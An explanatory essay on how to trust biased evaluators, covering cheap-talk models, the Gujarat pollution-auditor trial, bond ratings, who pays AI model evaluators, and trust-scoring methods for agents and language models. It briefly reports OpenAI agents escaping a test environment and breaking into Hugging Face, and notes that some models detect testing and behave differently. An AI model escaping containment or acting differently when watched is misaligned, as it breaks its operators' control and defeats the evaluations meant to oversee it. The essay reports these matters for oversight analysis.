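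The agent must know whether the inspector wants it to believe the score is high or low, since "the worst possible news" means the news he would most like to hide. The roofer's inspector hides low scores, while one working for a tile merchant hides high ones. If the agent doesn't know which of them it is dealing with, it can't tell whether a withheld score is low or high. But it doesn't need to know how strong the bias is, as long as the inspector always gains from a higher score and can show it without expense or effort. Provable reports are therefore useful when the agent can guess the direction of an evaluator's bias but not its strength.

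### Two evaluators who want opposite things

When nothing can be proved, a second evaluator may help. *A Model Of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) describes a decision-maker who consults two informed but biased experts, one after the other. Consulting both is always worthwhile if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

The budgeting example illustrates why. The first inspector still wants 0.1 more than the company does. A second inspector, from the accounts department, wants 0.1 less, and both know the exact cost. The agent listens only for statements that go against the speaker's interest. The first inspector may say "below 0.2", and the second may say "above 0.8". If neither speaks up, the agent concludes that the cost is between 0.2 and 0.8 and budgets 0.5.

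Neither inspector gains by lying. If the cost is exactly 0.2, the first inspector would like a budget of 0.3. He gets 0.1 by saying "below 0.2" and 0.5 by staying silent, and since 0.3 is halfway between them, he is equally happy with either. He therefore speaks up when the cost is lower and stays silent when it is higher. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the second inspector, who reports when the cost is above 0.8. Adding him cuts the company's typical error from 1,800 to 1,400. A second inspector who also wanted a bigger budget could not replace him, because he would say "above 0.8" too often.

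Krishna and Morgan find that experts never reveal the whole truth when each reports only once, but that experts with opposed biases may reveal it in a longer debate where they can rebut each other. This doesn't work when the biases are very strong. *A Model of Expertise* (1999), an earlier version of their paper, concluded that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value". In the example above, the range in which the first inspector can speak credibly shrinks to nothing when both biases reach 0.25.

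Opposed evaluators may also make a deal. Suppose an inflated budget is worth 2,000 to the tile merchant behind the first inspector, and the company offers the second inspector a bonus of 300 for exposing it. The merchant can pay the second inspector 500 to keep quiet, and both gain. To prevent this, the company must offer a bonus of at least 2,000, so that the second inspector loses at least as much by staying silent as the merchant gains from the lie. A secret deal leaves the company worse off than if it had hired one inspector it knew to be biased, because the company takes the second inspector's silence as confirmation of the budget.

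To use opposed evaluators safely, the agent must know that their interests conflict on the question at hand, that neither is too strongly biased, and that neither can cheaply pay off the other. Having different employers doesn't guarantee that their interests conflict, since two inspectors from rival firms may both profit from a larger repair.

### What people do in experiments

In laboratory experiments, people reveal more than these theories predict. Cai and Wang tested the cheap-talk model in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006). As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less information when their interests were further from the receivers'. But their messages were consistently more informative than even the most precise equilibrium allows. Average earnings were still close to the predictions, which suggests that receivers gained little from the extra information.

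*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes two patterns that recur across 25 years of experiments. Senders show little or no sign of dividing the scale into ranges, and they seem to add something to the true figure. If every inspector adds 0.1, an agent that knows this can subtract 0.1 and recover the exact figure, which is far more informative than a report of "above 0.3".

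This advantage may disappear once inspectors understand how the agent uses their reports, because each would then add more. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, also found overcommunication among Taiwanese participants, and sorted them by how many steps ahead they seemed to reason about the other player. In a simpler version of the game, with three possible states instead of five, behaviour was closer to the theory. Participants may therefore have been more honest than the theory predicts partly because the best lie was hard to work out, so an agent would be unwise to count on the same honesty from a professional who has made the same kind of report hundreds of times.

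## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

In the earlier examples, the housing company hired its own inspector, but often the party being inspected does the hiring. A roofer who chooses and pays the inspector doesn't need to bribe him, because the roofer can give the next job to someone more lenient. Factories likewise hire their own environmental auditors, and bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

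In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when someone other than the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. In every existing market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, so they set up a market without that arrangement, working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

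### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required outside audits of factories that are likely to pollute heavily. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor.

Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report. The average plant paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for its audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. The researchers concluded that, despite these rules, auditors often hadn't taken all the measurements they reported.

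The trial ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
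3. Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. These didn't affect anyone's pay, but they let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

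Under the old system, auditors seem to have made up many of their numbers. For dust from boiler chimneys, they reported 73% of plants just inside the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it, and 7% over it. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, the results were as follows:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
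| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Excess of "compliant" reports | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Its effect on what a report was worth is just as striking. Under the old system, a "compliant" reading was right at most 66% of the time, when 56% of all readings were compliant anyway. Its likelihood ratio was at most 1.5. Under the new system, the reading could be right up to 92% of the time, with a likelihood ratio of up to about 7. (Both are upper limits because they assume that every mistake favoured the plant.)

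Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39% of dust readings as just inside the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

#### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

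This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, and a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

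The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. More honest reports seem to have changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on the reports.

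#### What the trial can and cannot separate

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. The same would be true if the colleges checked readings but plants hired the auditors. If auditors received more money without checks, they could keep it and go on inventing numbers.

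The trial does rule out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported compliance less often at plants in the new system. This also shows that the auditors didn't become more honest just because they were earning more, since the extra income would have affected their work at both kinds of plant.

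The evidence about two of the changes is weaker. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonus helped, but anything else that changed for those plants at the start of that year could also have caused the rise. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too.

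In the first year, the auditors faced no stated penalty for inaccuracy, yet their reports were already more honest than those under the old system. The risk of losing certification or future assignments may have served as the fine in the earlier deterrence inequality.

Two years is a short time, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges could eventually start colluding with the auditors they check. The researchers also tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though the benefit figure depends on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

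### When bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until 1974, the agency Standard & Poor's charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done in 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

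Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. That lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

Using Moody's as a benchmark rules out bonds in general having become safer. It doesn't rule out other changes at S&P in 1974, such as new staff or methods, because there was only one switch and its date wasn't random. However, the rise occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, and a general change of method would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

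The study also has no measurements like the colleges'. It shows that S&P became more generous, but not that its new ratings were less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before.

#### Does reputation keep an agency honest?

Defenders of issuer-paid ratings say that an agency depends on investors' trust, so it wouldn't risk that trust for any single fee. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings, describes this argument but cites Jiang and colleagues among the evidence against it. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may work better where there are only a few auditors, but they think recent American history shows that it isn't enough without a regulator, even in very concentrated markets.

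As in Sobel's model, reputation restrains a rating agency only while keeping it is worth more than exploiting it. Investors also have trouble noticing an inflation of one-fifth of a rating category, since bonds with good ratings sometimes default anyway.

The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, concludes that issuer-paid ratings give a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that lower-rated securities defaulted more often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. This is good evidence that the ratings contained information about risk, but they could still have been inflated, because raising every rating by the same amount would leave their order unchanged.

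Charging investors also creates a conflict of interest, because an investor who already owns a bond would like it to have a high rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), a research summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports preliminary evidence that ratings lean towards what the paying client wants, though less so when a company has sophisticated investors who may scrutinise the result. Making the user pay instead of the issuer is therefore not enough if the user also has a preferred answer.

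### Who pays the evaluators of AI companies?

Companies that build the most capable AI models also use outside evaluators to test what their models can do, look for dangerous behaviour or review safety practices. Small groups such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce do much of this work, and most of them are nonprofits.

METR announced in August that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). When CNBC reported this in October, METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks, had raised $40 million.

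METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models and free computing power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and that some people on the project covered by the disclosure had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

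In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a contractor to report on what had happened. METR accepted no payment, so it had no fee to lose by being critical. But OpenAI chose the investigators, and METR would presumably like OpenAI to invite it again.

#### Access and publication

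AI companies decide who may test a model before its release, and for how long. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra but got four, according to its disclosure. It reduced the scope of its tests because an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

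Public funding doesn't solve this problem. In spring 2026, OpenAI reported that it had fixed a flaw in GPT-5.5's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the public had to take its word for that.

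No general rule determines who has the final say over publication. Evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for what their reports include or leave out. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites. When they don't, readers may have only the company's "system card", a document released with a new model that often gives few details about the methods behind the results. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to use evaluators with full editorial control.

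A company that can refuse an evaluator access next time can influence its report without a formal veto. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, said that evaluators had told her "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", as reported in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. An evaluator in that position may leave out the most damaging finding even if everything it writes is true.

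#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon endorsed the idea. Later that month, six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluators come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. They have access similar to an employee's, which is far more than outside groups usually get. But Anthropic pays for their work, and Accenture has a separate business promoting Anthropic's products to other companies. A harsh report could therefore hurt that business as well as the evaluation contract. NPR found that the two companies' press releases didn't mention this conflict.

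Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem. It said there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and that their funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It was also discussing a trial of some parts of embedded evaluation with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own funds.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to them, and he worried that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result.

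OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The public statements don't settle who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. An employee might tell an evaluator something that the evaluator needs and the company considers confidential. Whether that is misconduct depends on what the employee shared and what the rules allowed, neither of which is public. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who don't know what they're allowed to share may say less to evaluators. A contract that specifies whom evaluators may question, and about what, would help both sides.

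### The case for company-paid evaluators

Companies can pay for evaluations now, whereas California's agencies don't have to publish their criteria for verification organisations until May 2027, and an Illinois law on audits takes effect in 2028. Anthropic said it paid Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent. An imperfect evaluator inside the company this year may do more good than an ideal one in two years, especially as models change every few months.

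A company will probably also share more with evaluators it has chosen and whose contract protects its secrets. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, argues that credible audits need deep and secure access to non-public information, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest that financial auditors might need to stay with a client for longer than a year, because they must learn its books.

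Expertise is also scarce. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, counts only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people who know enough to do the work will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Excluding everyone with such ties could leave the work to people who can't do it well.

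Compulsory audits may also make companies less cooperative. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. This can make it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes.

These are good reasons for companies to cooperate with evaluators and fund their work, but weaker reasons for letting each company choose its evaluator, set the fee and end the contract. A regulator could charge every company a levy and use the money to send evaluators it chose itself. Gujarat's auditors would presumably have behaved the same if the plants had paid into the central fund, provided that no plant could influence its own auditor's pay.

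### California's laws and the expert report

In September 2026, California passed two laws on evaluators. SB 813, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets up a framework for *independent verification organisations*, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency.

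A week after the signing was announced, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend stronger rules by November 16. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the questions in the order include whether the largest developers should have independent verifiers on site and whether outsiders should verify the safety documents that companies file with the state.

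Newsom released the resulting 85-page report on November 18. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it as outside experts. According to Random Lengths News in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the report's main proposal on evaluation is that the state should set baseline standards and require independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment.

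CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the state would license evaluators and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. It would also consider assigning evaluators to companies instead of letting companies hire them. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees, and companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut down a model.

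The report also recommends funding a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. This suggests that its authors expect companies to keep paying for audits, whoever chooses the auditor.

These recommendations are not law. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. It also quotes praise from AVERI and Freedman, among others. The governor's office supplied these reactions, and both AVERI and Fathom had already been campaigning for independent audits, so the praise is weak evidence that the proposals would work.

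Other governments are taking different approaches. From 2028, the Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, includes verification organisations. Under Fathom's original proposal for such organisations, the government would license them to test whether companies meet safety criteria.

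### How close is this to the Gujarat system?

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | AI companies, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The plant | A random draw | Usually the company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a flat rate | Donors for METR, Anthropic for Accenture |
| Independent re-measurement | None at the plants before the trial's final season | 20% of readings | No common scheme |
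| Pay for accuracy | No | In the second year | No common scheme |

METR is closer to the new system than Accenture is, because its income doesn't come from the company it evaluates. But that is only one of the four changes made in the trial. Pooled funding, which Anthropic and several outside experts favour, would put other evaluators in the same position. If companies still chose among them, an evaluator with a reputation for severity might have plenty of money but no models to test.

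A licence that the state can revoke is worth having, but Gujarat could already decertify its auditors, and certified auditors still filed false reports. Illinois requires companies to commission their own audits, which resembles Gujarat's system before the trial. The proposal in California's report closest to the trial is to have the state assign evaluators, but the state would only "consider" doing so.

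Assigning evaluators would be more valuable with AI companies than with factories, but also harder. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so a firm that displeased one client could find others. There are only a few leading AI companies, so an evaluator shut out by one could lose much of its work. But there are also so few qualified evaluators that a random draw may often pick one with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills.

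Assigning evaluators also wouldn't help much if the company could still decide how long they stay and what they see. A state that assigns evaluators would therefore have to set a minimum term and give them the right to test the version the company releases. Unannounced visits would be useful too. In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day.

Re-measurement is probably the hardest feature to copy. Gujarat's auditors and the colleges used the same instruments and procedures, and the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. Some AI tests are like this, and a second group could rerun them on the same model. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the test setting. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and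 may behave differently. Two honest evaluators could then disagree about whether a model is safe, and there would be no correct reading to use in deciding how much each should be paid.

Paying evaluators for agreeing with each other would bring back the problems of peer prediction. A more modest check is to give several evaluators the same access and have them publish their methods. The signatories of the September letter and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists have each proposed part of this. Published methods would let other specialists see what an evaluator tested and what it left out, even when nobody yet knows the right answer.

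## How do agents learn whom to believe from experience and from one another?

Whoever chooses the inspector, the housing company gradually learns how good his verdicts are by seeing which of the roofs he approved leak. Its agent can keep count and ask other landlords what they have seen. *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Huynh, 2006) traces attempts to compute trust for software agents back to 1994. Most of this work concerns agents that have to deal with strangers, for example in online trade.

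### Counting successes and failures

The simplest score is the *beta reputation* estimate. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *Filtering trust opinions through reinforcement learning*, use it as the basis of their own model:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{successes}+\text{failures}+2}$$

Suppose the agent starts out thinking that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After it sees some verdicts turn out right or wrong, its beliefs about the rate follow a beta distribution, and the formula gives the mean of that distribution. An evaluator with no record therefore scores 0.5, and one correct verdict raises its score to 0.67 rather than 1.

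| Record | Score | 95% range for the true success rate | Chance that the true rate is below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 2.5% to 97.5% | 70% |
| 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 16% to 99% | 49% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 59% to 98% | 11% |
| 90 of 100 | 0.89 | 83% to 94% | under 0.01% |

The last two inspectors have similar scores, but the agent knows much more about the second. It might hire either for a garden shed. If a rate below 70% would be a disaster, it should prefer the one with 100 verdicts. To tell the two apart, it has to keep the counts as well as the scores.

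The formula assumes that the inspector's success rate stays the same. Because the rate may change, many systems give older results less weight. In simulations by Huynh's group, his FIRE model halved a result's weight every five rounds. With one verdict per round, even an endless record would count for no more than about eight fresh verdicts, so the agent never becomes very certain.

Yu and colleagues describe a rule for how long an agent should go on asking others. It relies entirely on second-hand reports at first and shifts towards its own experience until it has seen enough verdicts. To know the success rate within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, this rule requires

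$$N=\frac{1}{2\times0.1^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{1-0.95}\approx185$$

After 37 verdicts, the agent would give its own experience a weight of 20%. A company that sees ten roofs a year would need more than 18 years to collect 185 verdicts, so it has good reason to ask other landlords, though the rule doesn't protect it from those who lie.

### Discounting a second-hand report

Suppose a landlord says that the inspector was right about 90 roofs and wrong about 10. An agent that trusts the landlord completely can add those counts to its own, but one that trusts her less can first multiply both counts by a weight below 1. With a weight of 0.1, the landlord's report counts as 9 right and 1 wrong. The reported success rate is still 90%, but the agent is as unsure of it as if it had seen the inspector judge only ten roofs.

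The discount matters most when the agent has some experience of its own. If it has seen the inspector get 5 of 10 roofs right, adding the landlord's full counts gives a score of 0.86, while adding the discounted counts gives 0.68.

The weight the agent gives the landlord's report should reflect how accurate her reports are, which may have little to do with how well she runs her buildings. *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone whom others trust to write software but not to drive. If the landlord is repeating another landlord's report, the agent should discount for both of them by multiplying their weights, so two weights of 0.8 give 0.64.

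### Scoring the people who report

The agent still has to work out how much weight to give each witness. *On Handling Inaccurate Witness Reports*, by Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, treats reporting as a service like any other, so the agent can rate a witness by how well her reports matched its own later experience. Ratings run from −1 (worst) to +1 (best).

1. The agent collects witnesses' ratings of an inspector and decides whether to hire him.
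2. If it hires him, it gives his work a rating of its own afterwards.
3. It scores each witness by the distance *d* between her rating and its own. The score is 1 − *d* if *d* is below a tolerance, and −1 otherwise. The tolerance in the simulations was 0.5.
4. It averages each witness's scores over time, with more weight on recent ones. The average is her credibility.
5. When she next reports, it weights her ratings by her credibility. It ignores her if her credibility is zero or less.

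Suppose three landlords rate an inspector, and the agent then hires him and rates his work +0.2. Later the same landlords rate a second inspector.

| Landlord | Rating of the first inspector | Distance from the agent's +0.2 | Credibility | Rating of the second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.9 | 0.7 | −1 | +0.8 |
| B | +0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The unweighted average of the last column is +0.13, so the second inspector looks slightly better than neutral. With the new weights, the agent ignores A and the average falls to −0.24.

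The agent needs the tolerance because honest landlords can disagree, as when an inspector does careful work for one and hurried work for another. If the tolerance is too small, the agent punishes honest witnesses, and if it is too large, mild exaggerators keep some influence. Huynh and colleagues set the tolerance by hand to suit their simulation, in which honest ratings never varied by more than 0.5. Huynh's thesis adds a way to learn the tolerance.

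The agent gives a default credibility to any witness it has never dealt with. If the default is 0, the agent ignores newcomers until they prove accurate, and if it is 1, the agent believes them until they prove wrong. Huynh and colleagues used 0.5.

This method has two weaknesses. A witness can lie fairly often and still have some influence. If her honest ratings are off by 0.1 and she lies a quarter of the time, her average score is 0.75 × 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.425. She has to lie nearly half the time before the agent ignores her. She could also use honest ratings of small jobs to build credibility for one valuable lie, as in Sobel's model.

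The other weakness is that the agent can check a landlord's report on an inspector only by hiring him. If the landlord falsely praises a bad inspector, the agent hires him and finds out, but if she falsely condemns a good one, the agent hires someone else and trusts her as much as before.

#### The simulations

Huynh and colleagues tested the method in a simulated market with 95 service providers, of which 10 were good, 40 ordinary and 45 bad. Each job was worth between −10 and +10 to the buyer. One group of 500 buyers used the method and their own experience. A second group of 500 used SPORAS, an earlier system that pools everyone's ratings centrally without filtering out false ones. A third group of 500 chose providers at random and averaged about −1 per job.

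The hardest case was when every witness exaggerated how good the providers were. Buyers using the new method did well at first, because the good providers still had the highest ratings. Then they noticed that these providers performed worse than the untried ones were rated, so they switched to the untried ones and earned less. After enough disappointments they learned to ignore every witness and recovered by relying on their own experience, while buyers using SPORAS did not recover.

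False blame harmed SPORAS much less than exaggeration did, because the lying witnesses lowered every provider's rating by a similar amount and the good providers still ranked highest. When witnesses lied 25% or 75% of the time, the new method still performed well, while exaggeration harmed SPORAS in proportion to its frequency.

These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The liars in it distorted everyone's ratings in the same direction, whereas a real liar would praise a partner and criticise the partner's rivals, which changes how they rank against each other. SPORAS also had no defence against false reports, so it was easy to beat.

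#### Asking what a report has meant before

TRAVOS, a model that Luke Teacy and colleagues published in 2006, also learns from outcomes, but only those that followed similar reports from the same witness. When a witness says that an inspector is right about 90% of the time, the agent looks up earlier cases in which she said something similar and checks how those inspectors did. If they gave correct verdicts on 18 of 20 roofs, the agent assigns about an 82% probability to the true rate being between 80% and 100%, so it gives her report a lot of weight. If they were right on only 10 of 20, it assigns almost no probability to that range, and her report has almost no effect.

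This lets the agent treat a witness's praise and blame separately. If a landlord calls every inspector excellent except the dreadful ones, his praise is useless but his warnings are useful. FIRE's single credibility score would mix the two. But the agent needs more past reports from each witness, because it divides them into groups.

### Filters that side with the majority

A new agent has no past outcomes to score anyone against, but it can compare the reports with each other and discard those that don't fit. Andrew Whitby, Audun Jøsang and Jadwiga Indulska built a filter for beta reputation systems that combines all the reports, discards those too far from the combined opinion, and repeats with the rest.

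Suppose five honest landlords say that an inspector is right 40% of the time, and two of his friends say 95%. The average is 56%. The friends' reports are 39 points from the average and the landlords' only 16, so the filter drops the friends' reports and the estimate becomes 40%. With five friends and two honest landlords, the average is 79%. The landlords' reports are now 39 points away, so the filter drops them and the estimate becomes 95%. The agent is then worse off than without the filter, because the remaining reports all agree.

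Yu and colleagues make the same objection to this filter and to another that groups reports into clusters. Huynh and colleagues add that a witness who lies only occasionally can get past the filter. They also note that a related method by Bin Yu and Munindar Singh, which gradually lowers the weight of witnesses who prove wrong, had worked only where liars were a minority and false praise balanced false blame.

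Scoring witnesses by outcomes doesn't require an honest majority, as the simulation with no honest witnesses showed. After each job, Yu and colleagues' own model adjusts the weight of every witness it consulted and also how much it relies on witnesses compared with its own experience. They report that in simulations it was around 20% better than earlier methods at finding trustworthy providers when some reports were biased, and that its advantage was biggest when witnesses colluded with bad providers.

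### How people cheat a reputation system

Invented reports can reverse the ranking of two inspectors. Suppose a careless inspector has been right 5 times out of 10 and a careful one 9 times out of 10, so their scores are 0.50 and 0.83. If the careless inspector's friends report ten invented successes for him and ten invented failures for the careful inspector, the scores become 0.73 and 0.45. An agent that accepts these reports will hire the careless inspector and may never discover that the other was better. One remedy is to occasionally give an inspector with a bad second-hand reputation a small job and have someone check the work.

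False reports are more effective when one person can make them under many names. Computer scientists call this a *Sybil attack*, a term John Douceur introduced in 2002. If newcomers start with a credibility of 0.5, twenty new names have a combined weight of 10, slightly more than the 9.9 of eleven honest landlords with a credibility of 0.9 each. Starting newcomers at 0 prevents this at first, but whoever owns the names can have all twenty repeat one accurate rating, and they will all become credible. The agent would do better to count owners instead of names, which requires some proof of who owns each name.

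A person with a bad record can also take a new name. An inspector who has been right 2 times out of 10 scores 0.25, but under a new name he scores 0.5. A witness whom FIRE ignores can likewise return under a new name with a credibility of 0.5. The agent can remove this advantage by giving strangers a very low score, but honest newcomers then get that score too. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that some such disadvantage to newcomers is unavoidable where new names are free. Requiring a licence or a deposit makes a new name expensive, so the agent can give strangers a higher score.

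FIRE also lets an agent judge a stranger by references that the stranger supplies from people he has worked for, so the agent doesn't have to find witnesses. The stranger will choose his most flattering references, though, so they are better evidence that he can do good work than that he usually does.

### Can language models tell who is reliable?

Language models now work in teams and often read each other's answers, so they face the same problem. They could follow formulas like these, but in most systems they just read the history and decide whom to believe. To do this well, they need to be able to work out who is reliable and then decide correctly when to rely on them.

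Wang and colleagues tested only the first. Their data came from five real networks in which people had rated how much they trusted each other, including the product review site Epinions and two Bitcoin trading sites. They gave a language model three solved examples and some of the ratings around two people, then asked it to predict one person's rating of the other.

On the three networks whose ratings had no dates, the best language models predicted 67%, 85% and 88% of the ratings correctly, which is good for models given three examples. Specialised programs trained on 80% of the labelled ratings reached 74%, 87% and 88%. The Bitcoin sites were harder because expressions of distrust were rare. DeepSeek-V3 was the best of the three language models there, but the average of its accuracy on trusted people and its accuracy on distrusted people was only 65% on one site and 59% on the other. Guessing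 would give 50% on both.

The models had done far better when tested on how trust works, for example that it need not be mutual. The best combinations of model and instructions got over 97% of those questions right. The difference suggests that knowing the rules of trust isn't enough to judge real people from a noisy record.

False praise and false blame also misled the models. Wang and colleagues reversed 30% of the ratings given to DeepSeek-V3 for the smaller Bitcoin site, which lowered its score (F1, on a scale of 0 to 100) by 11 points. When they also gave the false ratings recent dates, the drop was 22 points. A preference for recent evidence helps an agent notice that someone has changed, but a liar can exploit it by making false ratings recent. Mislabelling the three solved examples did the most damage, lowering the score by 36 points. A defence that filtered ratings by date and added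 examples of attacks recovered 15 of the 22 points lost to recent false ratings and 29 of the 36 lost to mislabelling.

#### Picking the best of four advisers

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed a model five earlier questions with answers from four other models, its peers. The model then read the same peers' answers to a new question and had to give its own, choosing which peers to rely on. In the harder version, one peer was always right, and the other three gave wrong answers with convincing reasons.

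Earlier experiments with small models showed why peers' track records alone may not help. Qwen 2.5-3B learned to answer mathematics questions with two peers, one always right and one always wrong. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles on the test question, the model's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so it had evidently made little use of their records. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%.

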